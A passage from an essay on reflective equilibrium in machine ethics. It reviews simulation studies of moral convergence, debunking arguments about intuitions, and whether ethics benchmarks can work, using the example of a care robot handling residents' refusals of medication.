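In a second test, Freivogel took 30 topics and started from all 2,186 possible sets of commitments in each. A median of 870 starting points per topic led to a full equilibrium, and these reached a median of only 22 different end states. This answers critics who had suggested that reflective equilibrium might justify as many positions as there are starting points. It also gives a chance baseline for the figure of 27%. If all 22 end states were equally likely, two people would reach the same one by chance in about 5% of cases. In practice the rate would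 be somewhat higher, since some end states attract many more starting points than others.

However, in all 30 topics, every sentence and its negation each appeared in at least one end state. Someone could therefore reach either answer to any single question by starting from suitable judgements. A manager who wants to know whether the robot should accept a clear-headed resident's refusal would find 22 rulebooks easier to consider than 870, but those 22 might still include both answers. But the end states reached from a single starting point included every sentence and its negation in only 8 of 30,879 runs.

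The results depend on the weights in the score, as Freivogel's further simulations show.

| Weights: fit, systematicity, faithfulness | One person has a single end state | Two people reach the same one | Compatible pairs, before and after | Different end states per topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 83% | 34% | 18% → 57% | 16 |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 77% | 27% | 7% → 31% | 22 |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 78% | 31% | 5% → 31% | 32 |
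| 0.55, 0.20, 0.25 | 79% | 24% | 13% → 30% | 33 |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 78% | 15% | 13% → 23% | 55 |

Freivogel suggests that systematicity promotes agreement, because it leaves fewer theories to choose from. The last column supports this: the number of end states falls steadily as the weight on systematicity rises. How often two people reach the *same* end state seems to depend on faithfulness as well. In the two rows with a systematicity weight of 0.20, the number of end states is almost identical, but people agree less often when faithfulness has the higher weight. This is unsurprising, since faithfulness rewards people for staying close to where they started. (The weight on fit also differs between those two rows, so the comparison is not a clean one.)

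Designers could therefore bring people's conclusions closer together by changing the weights, but this would give nobody a new reason to hold those conclusions.

Freivogel's simulated people also never discuss their views with each other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon advises people who reach different equilibria to find out where their reasoning diverged. They may have started with different judgements, adjusted them differently or considered different principles. At each point of difference, they can ask who made the better decision and whether they should now revise their own view. If both can defend every decision, Scanlon is prepared to accept that their conflicting views are equally justified. Freivogel likewise expects people who discover a drastic disagreement to start revising again, but the model cannot show whether this would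 bring them closer together or polarise them.

### Ten people who judge one case at a time

Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, built a model that gave much less encouraging results. In it, a case is a list of yes-or-no features. A rule has a central case and a *tolerance*, the largest share of features on which another case can differ from the central one and still fall under the rule.

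For example, a rule for calling a nurse might use four features: the resident is confused, the harm would be grave, other people are in danger, and the resident has refused before. If the central case has all four and the tolerance is 0.25, the robot also calls a nurse in the four cases that lack just one of them. The simulations used five features, which allow 32 cases and 128 rules, excluding trivial rules that cover every case or none.

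Each simulated person starts with a rule and works through the cases:

1. Take a case that is still unclassified.
2. If the person has no intuition about it, classify it by the rule.
3. If the person has an intuition that agrees with the rule, classify it accordingly.
4. If the intuition and the rule conflict, resolve the conflict.

A person can resolve a conflict between their rule and an intuition by moving the central case, changing the tolerance, dropping the intuition or postponing the case. A postponed case loses its intuition, so the person classifies it by the rule on the second look. They cannot adopt a new rule that would reclassify a case they have already settled. Baumgaertner and Lassiter chose these simplifications to make success easier, and everyone is certain to bring their rule and their cases into agreement after looking at each case at most twice.

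Each simulated group had ten people. When they started with different rules, they reached nearly ten different equilibria on average. This is about what chance would produce, since ten people who each picked one of the 128 rules at random would hold between nine and ten different ones. The final rules also usually had little overlap.

People who all started with the same rule did better, but they too drifted apart, and drifted further when they had more intuitions. In the paper's example, two people hold a rule whose central case is yes-yes-yes-no, with a tolerance of 0.25. Both have the intuition that the rule should also cover no-yes-yes-yes, which differs from the central case in two features and so falls outside the tolerance. Each can fix this by changing one feature of the central case, but one person may change the first feature and the other the last, which leaves them with different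 rules. The new rules then classify later cases differently, and those cases restrict what each person can change afterwards. Each further intuition may create another conflict and another chance to diverge, whereas people with no intuitions would all keep the rule they started with.

People who usually changed the tolerance diverged less than those who usually moved the central case, because tolerance has only four levels. But someone who starts with a low tolerance and then meets a series of cases that seem intuitively wrong may keep narrowing the rule until it covers nothing, not even its central case.

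Groups did well at reaching a shared equilibrium when their members had nearly everything in common:

- the same starting rule
- the same habits for resolving conflicts
- the same view of which features matter most
- the same intuitions, in the same number of cases
- the same order of cases

Baumgaertner and Lassiter consider this combination very unlikely among real people. Even the last condition is hard to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites an experiment in which the order and framing of cases affected professional philosophers' judgements, and expertise did not reduce the effect.

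Baumgaertner and Lassiter present their result as a correction to Kelly and McGrath, who explained disagreement by different starting points. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, people can disagree even from the same starting point. But they use "intrapersonal convergence" to mean that a person reaches *some* equilibrium, not that the person reaches the same one every time. Ten people with identical starting points are in effect one person who goes through the process ten times. If the ten runs end differently, the model lacks intrapersonal convergence in the stricter sense, and by Kelly and McGrath's argument, people will then fail to converge with each other too.

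### Why a shared pattern did not help

In most of these simulations, the program assigned intuitions to cases at random, so the intuitions followed no pattern. Real intuitions are presumably more orderly, so Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran a version in which one feature was decisive. People could have an intuition in favour of a case only if it had that feature, and against a case only if it lacked it. To their surprise, this helped only when people had few intuitions. Once people had intuitions about at least a tenth of the cases, the pattern made no discernible difference. They compare the additional intuitions to noise that drowns out a signal.

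The form of the rules is a further explanation. Suppose there is an intuition about each of the 32 cases, and danger to other people decides them all. The obvious rule is "call a nurse if and only if other people are in danger". But a central case with a tolerance cannot express that rule, because it gives every feature equal importance. Sixteen rules, one for each case in which other people are in danger, tie for the best fit, and each matches only 22 of the 32 intuitions. So even people who share every intuition have no single best rule to find, and collecting more intuitions of the same kind cannot help them.

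### Why the two models give different results

| | Freivogel | Baumgaertner and Lassiter |
|---|---|---|
| People start with | a set of commitments | a rule |
| They consider | the whole topic at every step | one case at a time |
| Can they reverse a settled judgement? | yes, if this raises the score | no |
| A theory or rule is | any consistent set of sentences | one central case and a tolerance |
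| Comparison between | two people | ten people |

Simulated people in Freivogel's simulations can reconsider everything and abandon an early commitment when they find a neater theory, so an early accident need not have lasting effects. In Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, early choices constrain all later ones. Their simulated people also lack a preference for systematic theories, and that preference seems to be what leads Freivogel's to a few end states.

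The measures also differ, since ten people will occupy more positions than two however they reason. If ten people landed at random on Freivogel's 22 end states, each equally likely, they would occupy about eight of them, which sounds nearly as discouraging as "close to ten". Baumgaertner and Lassiter warn against ranking the models because the two represent different activities. They suggest their model might count as an extreme version of the other, in which the rule must fit the cases perfectly throughout.

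In machine ethics, designers who score finished rule systems against a complete test set resemble Freivogel's simulated people, while those who correct a robot's rules after each mistake are closer to Baumgaertner and Lassiter's. In the second case, the order of the mistakes may affect the final rules. Designers could reduce this risk by keeping every past case and refitting the rules to all of them after each new mistake.

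Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that real communities reach agreement mainly because their members influence one another. Judges follow earlier decisions, and philosophy teachers tell their students the accepted verdict on a thought experiment. In later models of this kind of influence, called *precedent*, people who start with identical commitments find the same rule without it only under implausible assumptions that leave nothing to chance. If two care homes agreed to follow each other's earlier rulings, their robots would behave alike, but the home that happened to rule first would have decided how both sets of robots behave.

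### Agreeing on one rule for different reasons

People who cannot agree on a whole moral theory may still agree on a particular rule. A utilitarian nurse might accept "Check for confusion" because it leads to good results overall, while a Kantian nurse accepts it because it respects the choices of clear-headed residents. Rawls hoped for something similar in politics, an *overlapping consensus* in which citizens with different moral and religious doctrines would accept the same political principles, each for their own reasons. He assumed that every doctrine has to support the principles, not merely be compatible with them.

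Lohse (2024), in *Overlapping consensus in pluralist societies*, tested this assumption with a variant of Beisbart, Betz and Brun's model. In this variant, people change only one sentence at a time, which Lohse considers more realistic for ordinary citizens. Each simulated society had four moral doctrines, twelve everyday moral judgements and one political conception of justice. A doctrine could support the political conception, contradict it or be neutral about it. Lohse also included two logical relations for which real examples were hard to find. People started with random everyday judgements, and Lohse recorded whether they ended up accepting the political conception.

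Over 70,000 runs, they accepted it 34.7% of the time on average. When all four doctrines supported it, the rate was 74.5%. When all four contradicted it or all four were neutral, nobody accepted it. When two supported it and the other two were neutral or opposed, the rate was between 33% and 38%, short of a majority.

These results agree with Rawls's assumption, but the failure of neutral doctrines follows from the design. The political conception was never among anyone's starting judgements and was not directly connected to their everyday ones, so people could accept it only through a doctrine. Lohse recognises this and proposes adding political judgements that the conception could explain by itself. A rule for a care robot would have an advantage over Lohse's political conception, because nurses already have judgements about refusals, and the rule can fit those directly even if their wider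 moral theories don't cover refusals.

### When a contest has to settle

Designers can also set up a contest in such a way that it is bound to settle on one system. If the candidates and the test set stay the same, three conditions are sufficient:

1. One system scores higher than all the others.
2. The search is certain to find it.
3. The weights in the score do not change.

A system's score then depends only on the system itself, so it makes no difference who runs the contest or which system they examine first. All three conditions can fail in practice. In the first round of the care-home contest, two systems tied. In the trolley example, the winner depended on the relative weights of faithfulness and systematicity.

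The search is easy when there are three candidates, because the designers can score them all. It is hard when a program builds its own candidates from many possible principles. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium* compared four versions of the model and found that in all of them the step-by-step process often could not reach some of the best positions. On larger topics, the versions that change one sentence at a time were also less likely to end at a best position. The results varied so much with the set-up that the paper warns against general conclusions. Freivogel's percentages call for the same caution, because they come from random seven-sentence topics and cannot be used to predict how often two hospitals would agree.

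If the test set must stay fixed to guarantee a winner, nobody can revise a judgement during the contest, so the nurses would have had to reconsider the religious refusal before it began. The guarantee also covers only one test set. Two care homes that meet all three conditions but have different panels of nurses may each settle on a system easily and still end up with different ones, as Ana and Ben did.

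### When more judgements narrow the field

Larger test sets can help produce a single winner. Suppose the nurses' judgements all reflect one underlying rule, but each has a 20% chance of being wrong because of tiredness or a misread chart. The designers compare the underlying rule with a rival. Only cases on which the two rules disagree can separate them. With one such case, the underlying rule has an 80% chance of matching more of the judgements than its rival. With five, the chance rises to 94%, and with eleven to 99%.

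This calculation assumes, among other things, that the mistakes are independent. If the nurses share a prejudice against religious refusals, and 80% of their judgements on the disputed cases follow it, the prejudiced rule will be ahead after eleven cases with the same 99% probability. The designers will see a clear winner either way, and they can't tell from the scores whether it is the prejudiced rule.

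The nurses' judgments also have to follow a single pattern. Suppose half of the nurses follow one rule and half follow another. Whenever the two rules differ, a randomly chosen nurse is equally likely to side with either, so each rule has an even chance of being ahead after 11 disputed cases, and the same chance after 1,001, and collecting more data would only show that the panel is divided.

Finally, the pattern has to be among the candidates, or at least close to one of them, which it was not in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's test with a decisive feature. Designers who suspect this problem can look at the cases that the best systems get wrong. Random mistakes should be scattered over all kinds of cases, whereas mistakes caused by a missing distinction tend to have something in common, as with the infectious patient whom "Check for confusion" originally overlooked.

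Cooper's claim assumes that people's objections to moral theories are noisy signs of a single pattern, which enough repairs would uncover. Designers could test this on a small scale by writing one rule system on utilitarian lines and another on Kantian lines, having a separate team repair each against the same growing collection of judgements, and comparing the two systems' verdicts on new cases. If Cooper is right, the verdicts should become more alike as the repairs continue. The same would happen if both teams were learning the same prejudice, so the designers would still need to examine the judgements themselves.

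## Why would fit to intuitions show that a moral theory is good?

A rule system can fit human moral intuitions much better than its rivals and still be a bad one. Fit measures agreement with what people already think about right and wrong, so designers who put the best-fitting system into a robot need a reason to value that agreement. The usual reason is an analogy with science. Scientists test hypotheses against observations, and on this view, philosophers can test moral principles against intuitions in much the same way.

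### Intuitions as observations

The philosopher Gilbert Harman set out this comparison in *Ethics and observation*, the opening chapter of a 1977 book, before attacking it. His example is the principle that one should always choose five people alive and one dead over one alive and five dead. In the first case, a doctor in an emergency room can save either one badly injured patient or five others. Saving the five seems right, which confirms the principle. In the second case, five patients are dying because each needs a different organ, and a healthy person with the right tissue type is in the hospital for routine tests. The principle implies that the doctor should cut up the healthy person and share out the organs, which is surely wrong, so the principle fails.

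Harman accepts much of the comparison between moral intuitions and scientific observations. Scientific observations also depend on what the observer already believes, since nobody can see that children are setting fire to a cat without knowing what children, cats and fire are. Someone with moral views sees just as directly that the children are doing wrong. In both science and ethics, when a judgement conflicts with a principle, people sometimes change the principle and sometimes decide the observer was biased.

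For Harman, the difference is in what explains the observation. A physicist sees a trail in a cloud chamber, a container of vapour in which charged particles leave visible tracks, and thinks, "There goes a proton." This thought supports the physicist's theory only because the best explanation of it includes a real proton. The theory explains the proton, which explains the trail, which explains the thought. If the physicist's training would have produced the same thought without a proton, the thought would not be evidence for the theory.

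To explain why someone who sees the children burning the cat thinks "That's wrong", we have to mention the children, the petrol and the onlooker's moral outlook. Adding that the act really is wrong seems to explain nothing further, so the judgement is evidence only about the onlooker. Harman thinks that observation supports even mathematics better than it supports ethics. Nobody can perceive the number twelve, but physicists need arithmetic to explain what they observe, and nobody needs a basic moral principle for that. If Harman is right, a rule that matches all six of the nurses' judgements describes the nurses well, but the match is not evidence that the rule is correct.

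The best reply came from Nicholas Sturgeon, who asked in 1985 whether people would have made the same judgement if the act had not been wrong. For burning the cat not to be wrong, something else about the act would have to be different. If the cat were a toy that feels nothing, for example, the onlooker would not have condemned the children. So the wrongness does affect the judgement, by way of the suffering. This reply assumes that causing needless suffering is wrong, which a sceptic will not accept, but the physicist also assumes a theory of protons when reading the trail. Sturgeon's reply therefore works for people who already accept some moral principles and want to test others, as anyone designing a care robot does, but it doesn't help someone who doubts all moral principles at once.

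Harman also limited the objection. We can have evidence for claims about the average American, even though such claims never explain our observations of a particular American. If wrongness similarly consists of ordinary facts, such as facts about suffering, then evidence of those facts is evidence of wrongness. But it is hard to say which facts these are, because rival moral theories disagree about which facts make something wrong.

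The designers can still ask Harman's question. When they remove the danger to others from the infection case, the nurses' answer changes, so the danger explains the answer. The answer also changes when they remove the resident's religion from the last case. Experiments like these can identify the cause of each judgement, but they cannot show that danger is a good reason to call a nurse and religion a bad one.

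### Is science really like that?

The philosopher Sophie Grace Chappell, in *Ethical Evidence, Ethical Experience, and Shamelessness*, objects that the comparison misdescribes science by assuming that scientists collect data points and then look for a general law that fits them. Some do, but many measure things, such as atmospheric carbon dioxide, or invent things, such as vaccines. Even those who seek explanations often want to explain one particular thing, such as the San Andreas Fault. Chappell finds the picture even less plausible in ethics, where it is unclear what "moral data" could be. People also learn about right and wrong from stories and from moments when a value suddenly strikes them, and neither of these resembles an instrument reading.

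The comparison can still hold despite most of these objections. Some scientists do fit general laws to data, even if vaccine researchers do not, and designers who need general rules for a robot have a similar task. The alternative sources of evidence are also more like intuitions than they sound. The philosopher Tom Hurka, commenting on Chappell's post, asked how being struck by a value differs from having an intuition of it. He added that many people who speak of intuitions at least admit that an intuition can be mistaken.

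Chappell also gives priority to first-person accounts by people who have suffered a wrong, and this part of her argument is harder to answer. If slave owners say that slavery did the slaves no real harm, the slaves are uniquely placed to contradict them. A test set made of short case descriptions and nurses' verdicts leaves out a resident's account of what it was like when staff overrode a refusal. That account might change the verdicts, and a perfect fit with the existing verdicts would not show that it was missing.

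Another commenter on the post described a disanalogy that favours Harman. If a doctor took a plague vaccine back to the 1300s, people would soon accept that the doctor's theory was right, because their neighbours would stop dying. No comparable event forces people to give up a mistaken moral theory.

Peter Singer (2005), in *Ethics and Intuitions*, rejects the comparison because a scientific theory explains why the data are as they are, while a moral theory answers the question of what we ought to do. He argues that the right answer might contradict every ordinary moral judgement. Singer is correct that explaining people's judgements is not the purpose of ethics. History could explain them better, for example by tracing attitudes to suicide and abortion to centuries of Christian teaching. But someone deciding what to do still needs some evidence for one answer over another, and Singer's point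 does not show that moral judgements cannot provide any.

### Bad input, bad output

Singer had already asked in 1974 why anyone should trust the judgements that go into reflective equilibrium. They might come from abandoned religions, from distorted views about sex, or from customs that helped a group survive in conditions that no longer exist. Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that confidence in a moral belief does not make it credible. He also argued that agreement among beliefs makes them more credible only if some of them are already credible for some other reason, since a novel can be consistent and still be fiction. In 1985 he described the method as a reshuffling of one's initial prejudices.

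*Virtuously Circular* (Freivogel, 2023) retells a well-known example from Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett (1980). A roulette player bets on 23 because it has not come up for a long time. The player also accepts the general principle that an outcome becomes more likely the longer it fails to occur. The principle fits this bet and all the player's similar bets, so the principle and the judgments behind the bets are in equilibrium even though they are all wrong.

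Defenders answer that the player's equilibrium is too narrow. Once the player learns some probability theory, they will find that it conflicts with the principle. They could try to reform probability theory instead, but it works in so many other places that giving up the principle would be far less disruptive. This is a good answer for roulette, because anyone can check probability theory's record of success. Moral background theories have no such record, and the people who hold a prejudice may also have written the theory that is supposed to correct it.

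Rechnitzer and Schmidt, in *Reflective Equilibrium is Enough*, reply that critics pay too much attention to the starting judgements. They prefer to examine doubtful judgements during the process and to rely on other people taking part in it. The care-home nurses gave up their judgement about the religious refusal in this way, because it clashed with another of their judgements. But a prejudice that clashed with none of their other judgements would have survived. Suppose the nurses believed that staff should override every refusal by a resident over eighty, and had always judged accordingly. Nothing in their views would count against the belief, and only someone from outside the panel would be likely to challenge it.

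In *A Phenomenal Defense of Reflective Equilibrium*, Ellis and McBrayer (2019) address the complaint that reflective equilibrium has no principled reason to rely on some inputs rather than others. They argue that if something seems true to a person, that person has some reason to believe it until a reason for doubt appears. This explains why people may start from their intuitions, but it gives a monstrous principle the same initial credit if it seems true to someone. One could require inputs that are credible on other grounds, but Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pointed out in 2010 that the interesting question would then be what makes those inputs credible, which the method does not answer.

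The objection is more serious when people agree. Agreement is evidence that people are right only if they would have been less likely to agree had they been wrong, and a shared prejudice can produce agreement as readily as a shared insight. Suppose the designers think their nurses are equally likely to share an insight or a prejudice about some question, and that the nurses would be 90% likely to agree in either case. After the nurses agree, the two explanations are still equally likely. Now suppose a second panel, whose members had a different upbringing, gives the same verdict. If this was 90% likely given a shared insight but only 30% likely given the first panel's prejudice, the odds become three to one in favour of insight, a probability of 75%.

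A second panel helps only if it lacks the suspected cause of error. Singer argues that some causes are common to all humans, so even universal agreement may show only that people share an evolutionary history. Any human panel the designers recruit will share that history too.

### Does the method only tidy up prejudices?

Part of the objection is that reflective equilibrium is too conservative, because people who use it remove a few contradictions from their views and keep nearly everything else. Freivogel's *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?* tests this by comparing Beisbart, Betz and Brun's formal model of reflective equilibrium with two deliberately conservative baseline procedures.

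The first baseline, *streamlining*, has three steps:

1. If the starting judgements contradict one another, drop as few as possible to make them consistent.
2. Choose a smallest set of the remaining judgements from which all the others follow, and use it as the theory.
3. Accept everything that follows from the theory.

In the earlier trolley example, streamlining keeps all three starting judgements. They are consistent and none follows from the others, so the theory is just a list of those judgements, and the only new commitment is to reject the general ban on killing one person to save more. Under the formal model with Freivogel's weights, the person instead accepted the ban and reversed their judgement about the switch.

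The second baseline, *simplistic adaptation*, is cruder still. It keeps the starting judgements if they are consistent and otherwise drops one at random.

Freivogel generated 225 sets of connected sentences and combined each with 25 sets of starting judgements and two settings of the weights, which made 11,250 combinations. The results depended on the weights.

| Test | Baseline | Model with one setting | Model with the other |
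|---|---|---|---|
| How far the final judgements are from the starting ones | Streamlining | worse | better |
| Whether inconsistent starting judgements stay inconsistent | Simplistic adaptation | worse | better |
| How few principles the final view needs | Streamlining | about the same | better |

The settings that did well generally gave a lot of weight to fit and systematicity. *Virtuously Circular* gives further evidence about the weights. Across 276,000 simulated set-ups, Freivogel checked how many of the end points with the highest possible score were full equilibria, in which the theory matches the commitments exactly. On average, 74% were full equilibria when fit weighed more than faithfulness, compared with 13% when it did not. The share rose to 93% when fit weighed more than three times as much. When faithfulness was weighted heavily enough, the best-scoring position could contain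 a contradiction.

Freivogel chose the five settings in the earlier convergence tests from the region where full equilibria are common and, for contrast, added two from a region where they are rare. In both added settings, fit has a weight of only 0.10. In one, systematicity has a weight of 0.55 and faithfulness 0.35, and in the other those two weights are reversed.

These simulations refute the claim that the method must be conservative. They do not resolve the criticism about bad input, because a person can move far from their starting judgements in the wrong direction. The simulated sentences had no content, so none of them was a prejudice or an insight. The preference for systematic theories works against only some prejudices. It counts against an odd exception for religious refusals, but a rule that staff should override everyone over eighty would score very well because it is short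 and decides many cases. If a nurse rightly objected to overriding a particular resident of eighty-five, a high weight on systematicity would favour giving up that objection.

### Debunking arguments

A *debunking argument* is an argument that a judgement lacks authority because of what caused people to hold it. It is more specific than the complaint about bad input because it identifies a cause and explains why that cause is unreliable.

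The psychologist and philosopher Joshua Greene compares moral thinking to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. Greene's 2014 argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People make some moral judgements through fast, emotional responses and others through slow, deliberate reasoning.
2. A fast response works well only if trial and error has shaped it, through evolution, culture or personal experience.
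3. Some moral problems are so new that none of these has prepared people for them.
4. If a fast response gave the right answer to such a problem, it would do so by luck.
5. People should therefore rely less on fast responses, and more on reasoning, when a problem is unfamiliar.

The lecture notes *Against Reflective Equilibrium* claim that if a reconstruction of this argument is right, Rawls's method will reliably lead to incorrect conclusions. That goes too far, because a judgement from an unreliable source may still be true. It follows only that nobody can count on the method's conclusions.

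For machine ethics, the third premise matters most. Hardly anyone has experience of choosing which pedestrians a driverless car should hit, so intuitions about such cases are clearly open to challenge. An experienced nurse, by contrast, has dealt with hundreds of refusals and learned which decisions leave residents ill, angry or grateful, but must still judge how much each of these outcomes matters. Whether a robot should override a refusal is also a newer question than whether a nurse should.

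Singer's 2005 argument starts with the trolley problem. Most people would divert the trolley but would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it.

1. The two judgements differ because pushing someone arouses a strong negative emotion and throwing a switch does not.
2. People have this emotional response because their ancestors lived in small groups, where all violence was at close quarters. Nobody could kill with a railway switch until the past century or two.
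3. It makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was possible a million years ago.
4. So there is very probably no moral difference between the two cases, and no point in looking for a principle that justifies both judgements.
5. Other considered judgements also come from evolved responses, so there is little point in designing a moral theory to match them.

The evidence for the first premise comes from brain-scanning experiments by Greene and colleagues. Areas associated with emotion were more active when people considered "personal" cases like the footbridge. People who accepted a personal harm that saved more lives took longer to answer than those who rejected it, as if they had to overcome a first reaction. Singer called the results preliminary, and in 2009 McGuire and colleagues weakened the evidence from response times by reanalysing the data. They found that the difference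 depended on a few dilemmas in which nearly everyone had quickly rejected the harm.

Singer also cites work by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about an adult brother and sister who had sex once, in secret, using two forms of contraception. Most people condemned it immediately, gave up their reasons one by one when the story ruled them out, and still insisted that it was wrong. The care-home nurses, by contrast, changed their judgement when they could not defend it.

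The third premise is a moral claim, so neither the scans nor the evolutionary history can establish it. Singer acknowledges that the data prove no moral view without further argument. Selim Berker objected in 2009 that the argument depends on the judgement that personal contact is morally irrelevant, which looks like an intuition too.

Even if the debunking argument succeeds, it does not show which of the two judgements to give up. Singer concludes that one should push the stranger, because five deaths are worse than one. In the worked example based on Judith Jarvis Thomson's later view, the person also treats the two cases alike, but concludes that one should neither push the stranger nor turn the trolley.

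### Can intuitions be defended?

In a 2000 essay, the philosopher Jeff McMahan defended intuitions as a fallible starting point for moral inquiry. On his view, people discover principles by looking for something deeper that explains their judgements about cases. Once found, the principles can justify the judgements that led to them. An intuition therefore has some initial credibility, which further inquiry can strengthen or destroy. Someone who is certain that the doctor must not cut up the person in Room 306 may reasonably be surer of that than of any argument for a theory that permits it.

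This defence is compatible with debunking some intuitions. A person can learn that one intuition has a disreputable cause and discard it while keeping the rest, as an astronomer discards readings from a faulty telescope. Singer says that scientists may reject observations only if they can explain what went wrong. A successful debunking argument provides that explanation for an intuition, so it makes ethics look more like science.

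Singer replies that wide reflective equilibrium is close to vacuous if it allows people to reject any judgement for any good reason. He is right that people can then no longer use it to predict what the final theory will look like. But it still rules out rejecting a judgement without a reason that fits with everything else the person believes.

A more direct reply is that debunking arguments also apply to the critics' own principles. Utilitarianism too needs a starting point, such as the belief that suffering is bad or that one person's good matters no more than another's. Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that evolution can explain the belief that pain is bad as easily as it explains attachment to one's family. If an evolutionary cause discredits a belief, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad.

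Singer anticipates the objection and makes an exception for "rational intuitions". He argues that natural selection gave people no general concern for strangers, so it cannot be the source of the thought that five deaths are worse than one. He relies here on the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought it self-evident that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than any other's.

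The exception gives some reason to doubt that *all* moral beliefs are equally suspect. Evolution explains a preference for one's own children much better than it explains impartiality. But impartiality is only a rule for counting goods and harms, and people still have to know what is good or harmful. A principle can also be false even if evolution doesn't explain it. Singer believes in Sidgwick's principle because it seems clearly true on reflection, which is the same reason other people give for sparing the person in Room 306. He admits that it is not easy even to say what a rational basis for a moral judgement would be. The lecture notes on Greene's argument likewise extend it from judgements about particular scenarios to debatable moral principles.

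We can trust eyesight even though evolution shaped it, because ancestors who saw dangers such as cliffs accurately were more likely to survive. Sharon Street argued in 2006 that no equally good explanation connects survival with independent moral truths. Parents who care for their children leave more descendants whether or not any moral fact requires that care. According to Street, reflection cannot easily correct evolution's influence, because people can only evaluate some of their evolved judgements by means of others. She still thought there were moral truths, but concluded that they depend on what people value.

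### What fit shows depends on what morality is

A *realist* thinks that moral truths hold whatever anybody believes. For a realist, a rule's fit with good judgements is fallible evidence that the rule is true, provided that the judgements have some connection with the truth. Harman, Brandt and Street all attack this condition, so realists have the most to lose from their arguments. A realist can accept that every nurse on the panel is wrong, and that the best-fitting rule is wrong too.

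Scanlon, as quoted by Freivogel, says that a person can be justified in accepting a principle even if the principle itself is not justified, because there may be objections that the person could not have known about. Designers who held a careful contest might therefore be blameless for installing a bad rule, but the residents would still have to live with it.

For a *constructivist*, moral truth depends on what people would accept after suitable reflection. A moral theory is then correct if it belongs to a good equilibrium, and there is no further fact that it might fail to match. Harman's point that no causal chain links moral facts to observers is not a problem for constructivists, because they never claimed that there was one. Singer counts Rawls's later work as constructivist. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls looked for reasonable grounds of agreement based on people's conception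 of themselves and their society.

Constructivists can still object to prejudice. They can say that the nurses' first judgement about the religious refusal was incorrect because it did not survive reflection. But they have to say more about a prejudice that does survive. Singer complains that people with different conceptions of themselves may construct different principles, and that neither set would then be the true one. This worry is more than theoretical, because in Freivogel's simulations people with different starting points usually reached different end states. A constructivist can accept the variety, or require so much of "suitable reflection" that only decent views pass. But those requirements would then determine much of what counts as moral, and somebody would have to defend them.

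Some people also only want machines that others can accept. For them, fit is the goal, and they need no theory of moral truth. Harman's objection and the debunking arguments don't affect their position, because they already treat the nurses' judgements as facts about the nurses. Someone could take the same position and think there are no moral facts. In the chapter after *Ethics and observation*, Harman introduces a moderate version of that view, on which moral judgements express feelings or give instructions and do not describe anything.

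This practical aim is easier to reach, but a high score does not guarantee it. People may approve of a rule when they read a short description of it, then reject it when they have to live under it. A rule that satisfies the nurses may anger the residents. A robot that everyone accepts may also treat someone unjustly, and the practical aim alone gives no reason to object to that.

### Is a benchmark of machine ethics impossible?

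Travis LaCroix and Alexandra Sasha Luccioni argued in 2022 that nobody can build a benchmark for how ethical an AI system is. A benchmark needs test cases with correct answers and a way to measure how close a system comes to them. In ethics, the correct answers would have to be moral truths, and philosophers disagree about what those are and whether there are any. Developers who use people's verdicts as the answers are measuring agreement with those people. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about *values* instead of ethics, because people will then naturally ask whose values a system has.

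If realism is true, "impossible" is too strong. Correct answers exist, and people's verdicts may be an imperfect guide to them, much as doctors' readings of an X-ray are an imperfect guide to what is on it. But a later biopsy can show that the doctors were wrong, and no comparable test exists for moral verdicts. This makes high scores hard to interpret. Suppose the nurses are right about 90 cases in 100, and a robot is scored on how often it agrees with them. A robot that was right about all 100 would score 90%, while one that copied every verdict, including the mistakes, would score 100%. Beyond a certain point, robots with higher scores would be worse, and nobody could tell from the scores where that point was.

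A constructivist can define the correct answers as those people would give in reflective equilibrium. But a benchmark records verdicts at one moment. The final version of "Check for confusion" matches only five of the nurses' original six verdicts, because the nurses had not yet changed their minds about the religious refusal. A version with an extra clause against religious residents would match all six. A constructivist benchmark would have to change whenever its judges had good reason to change their views, and it would be valid only for people who share their equilibrium.

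LaCroix and Luccioni's argument does not undermine the practical view, and their advice is easy to follow. The designers can build a good test of whether a robot's decisions are acceptable to nurses, as long as they describe it as that. They could build another for residents, and the same robot might pass the nurses' test but fail the residents'.

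## Which judgements should count, and how much?

A rule's score depends on the test cases as well as on the people who judge them. Two of the care-home designers' first rules were "Always accept" and "Prevent harm" (under which the robot calls a nurse whenever a missed dose would harm anyone). Suppose the designers score both rules on ten refusals, then replace four of the ten with refusals of another kind.

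| Kind of refusal | Nurses' judgement | Rule that matches | First test set | Second test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear-headed resident, harm only to self | accept | Always accept | 6 | 2 |
| Confused resident, harm to self | call | Prevent harm | 2 | 6 |
| Danger to other people | call | Prevent harm | 1 | 1 |
| No harm to anyone | accept | both | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of "Always accept"** | | | **7** | **3** |
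| **Score of "Prevent harm"** | | | **4** | **8** |

"Always accept" wins the first contest 7 to 4 and loses the second 8 to 3, although the rules are the same and no nurse has changed a judgement. Only cases where two rules give different verdicts can make their scores differ, so whoever chooses the mix of these cases can decide which rule wins.

This doesn't affect a rule that fits every kind of case. The revised "Check for confusion" scores ten out of ten on both test sets, and would on any other mix of these four kinds of case. A comparison of general moral theories is unlikely to include one that fits every kind.

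The designers could use the same mix of cases that the robot will meet at work, for instance every refusal in the home's records for a year. That would show how often each rule goes wrong, but not how badly. If most refusals come from clear-headed residents, "Always accept" will score highly even if following it lets a confused resident die once a year.

### Ten versions of one dilemma

A test set can also include the same intuition many times. Suppose it has 14 cases. Ten are versions of one dilemma, in which a clear-headed resident refuses a medicine at some risk to their own health. Only the name, the medicine and the time of day vary. The other four are separate dilemmas in which the nurses would want a call. The rule "Always accept" matches the ten versions and "Prevent harm" matches the other four cases, so a plain count gives them 71% and 29%. If the designers instead give each dilemma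 a total weight of 1, each of the ten versions counts for a tenth. "Always accept" then scores 1 out of 5 and "Prevent harm" 4 out of 5.

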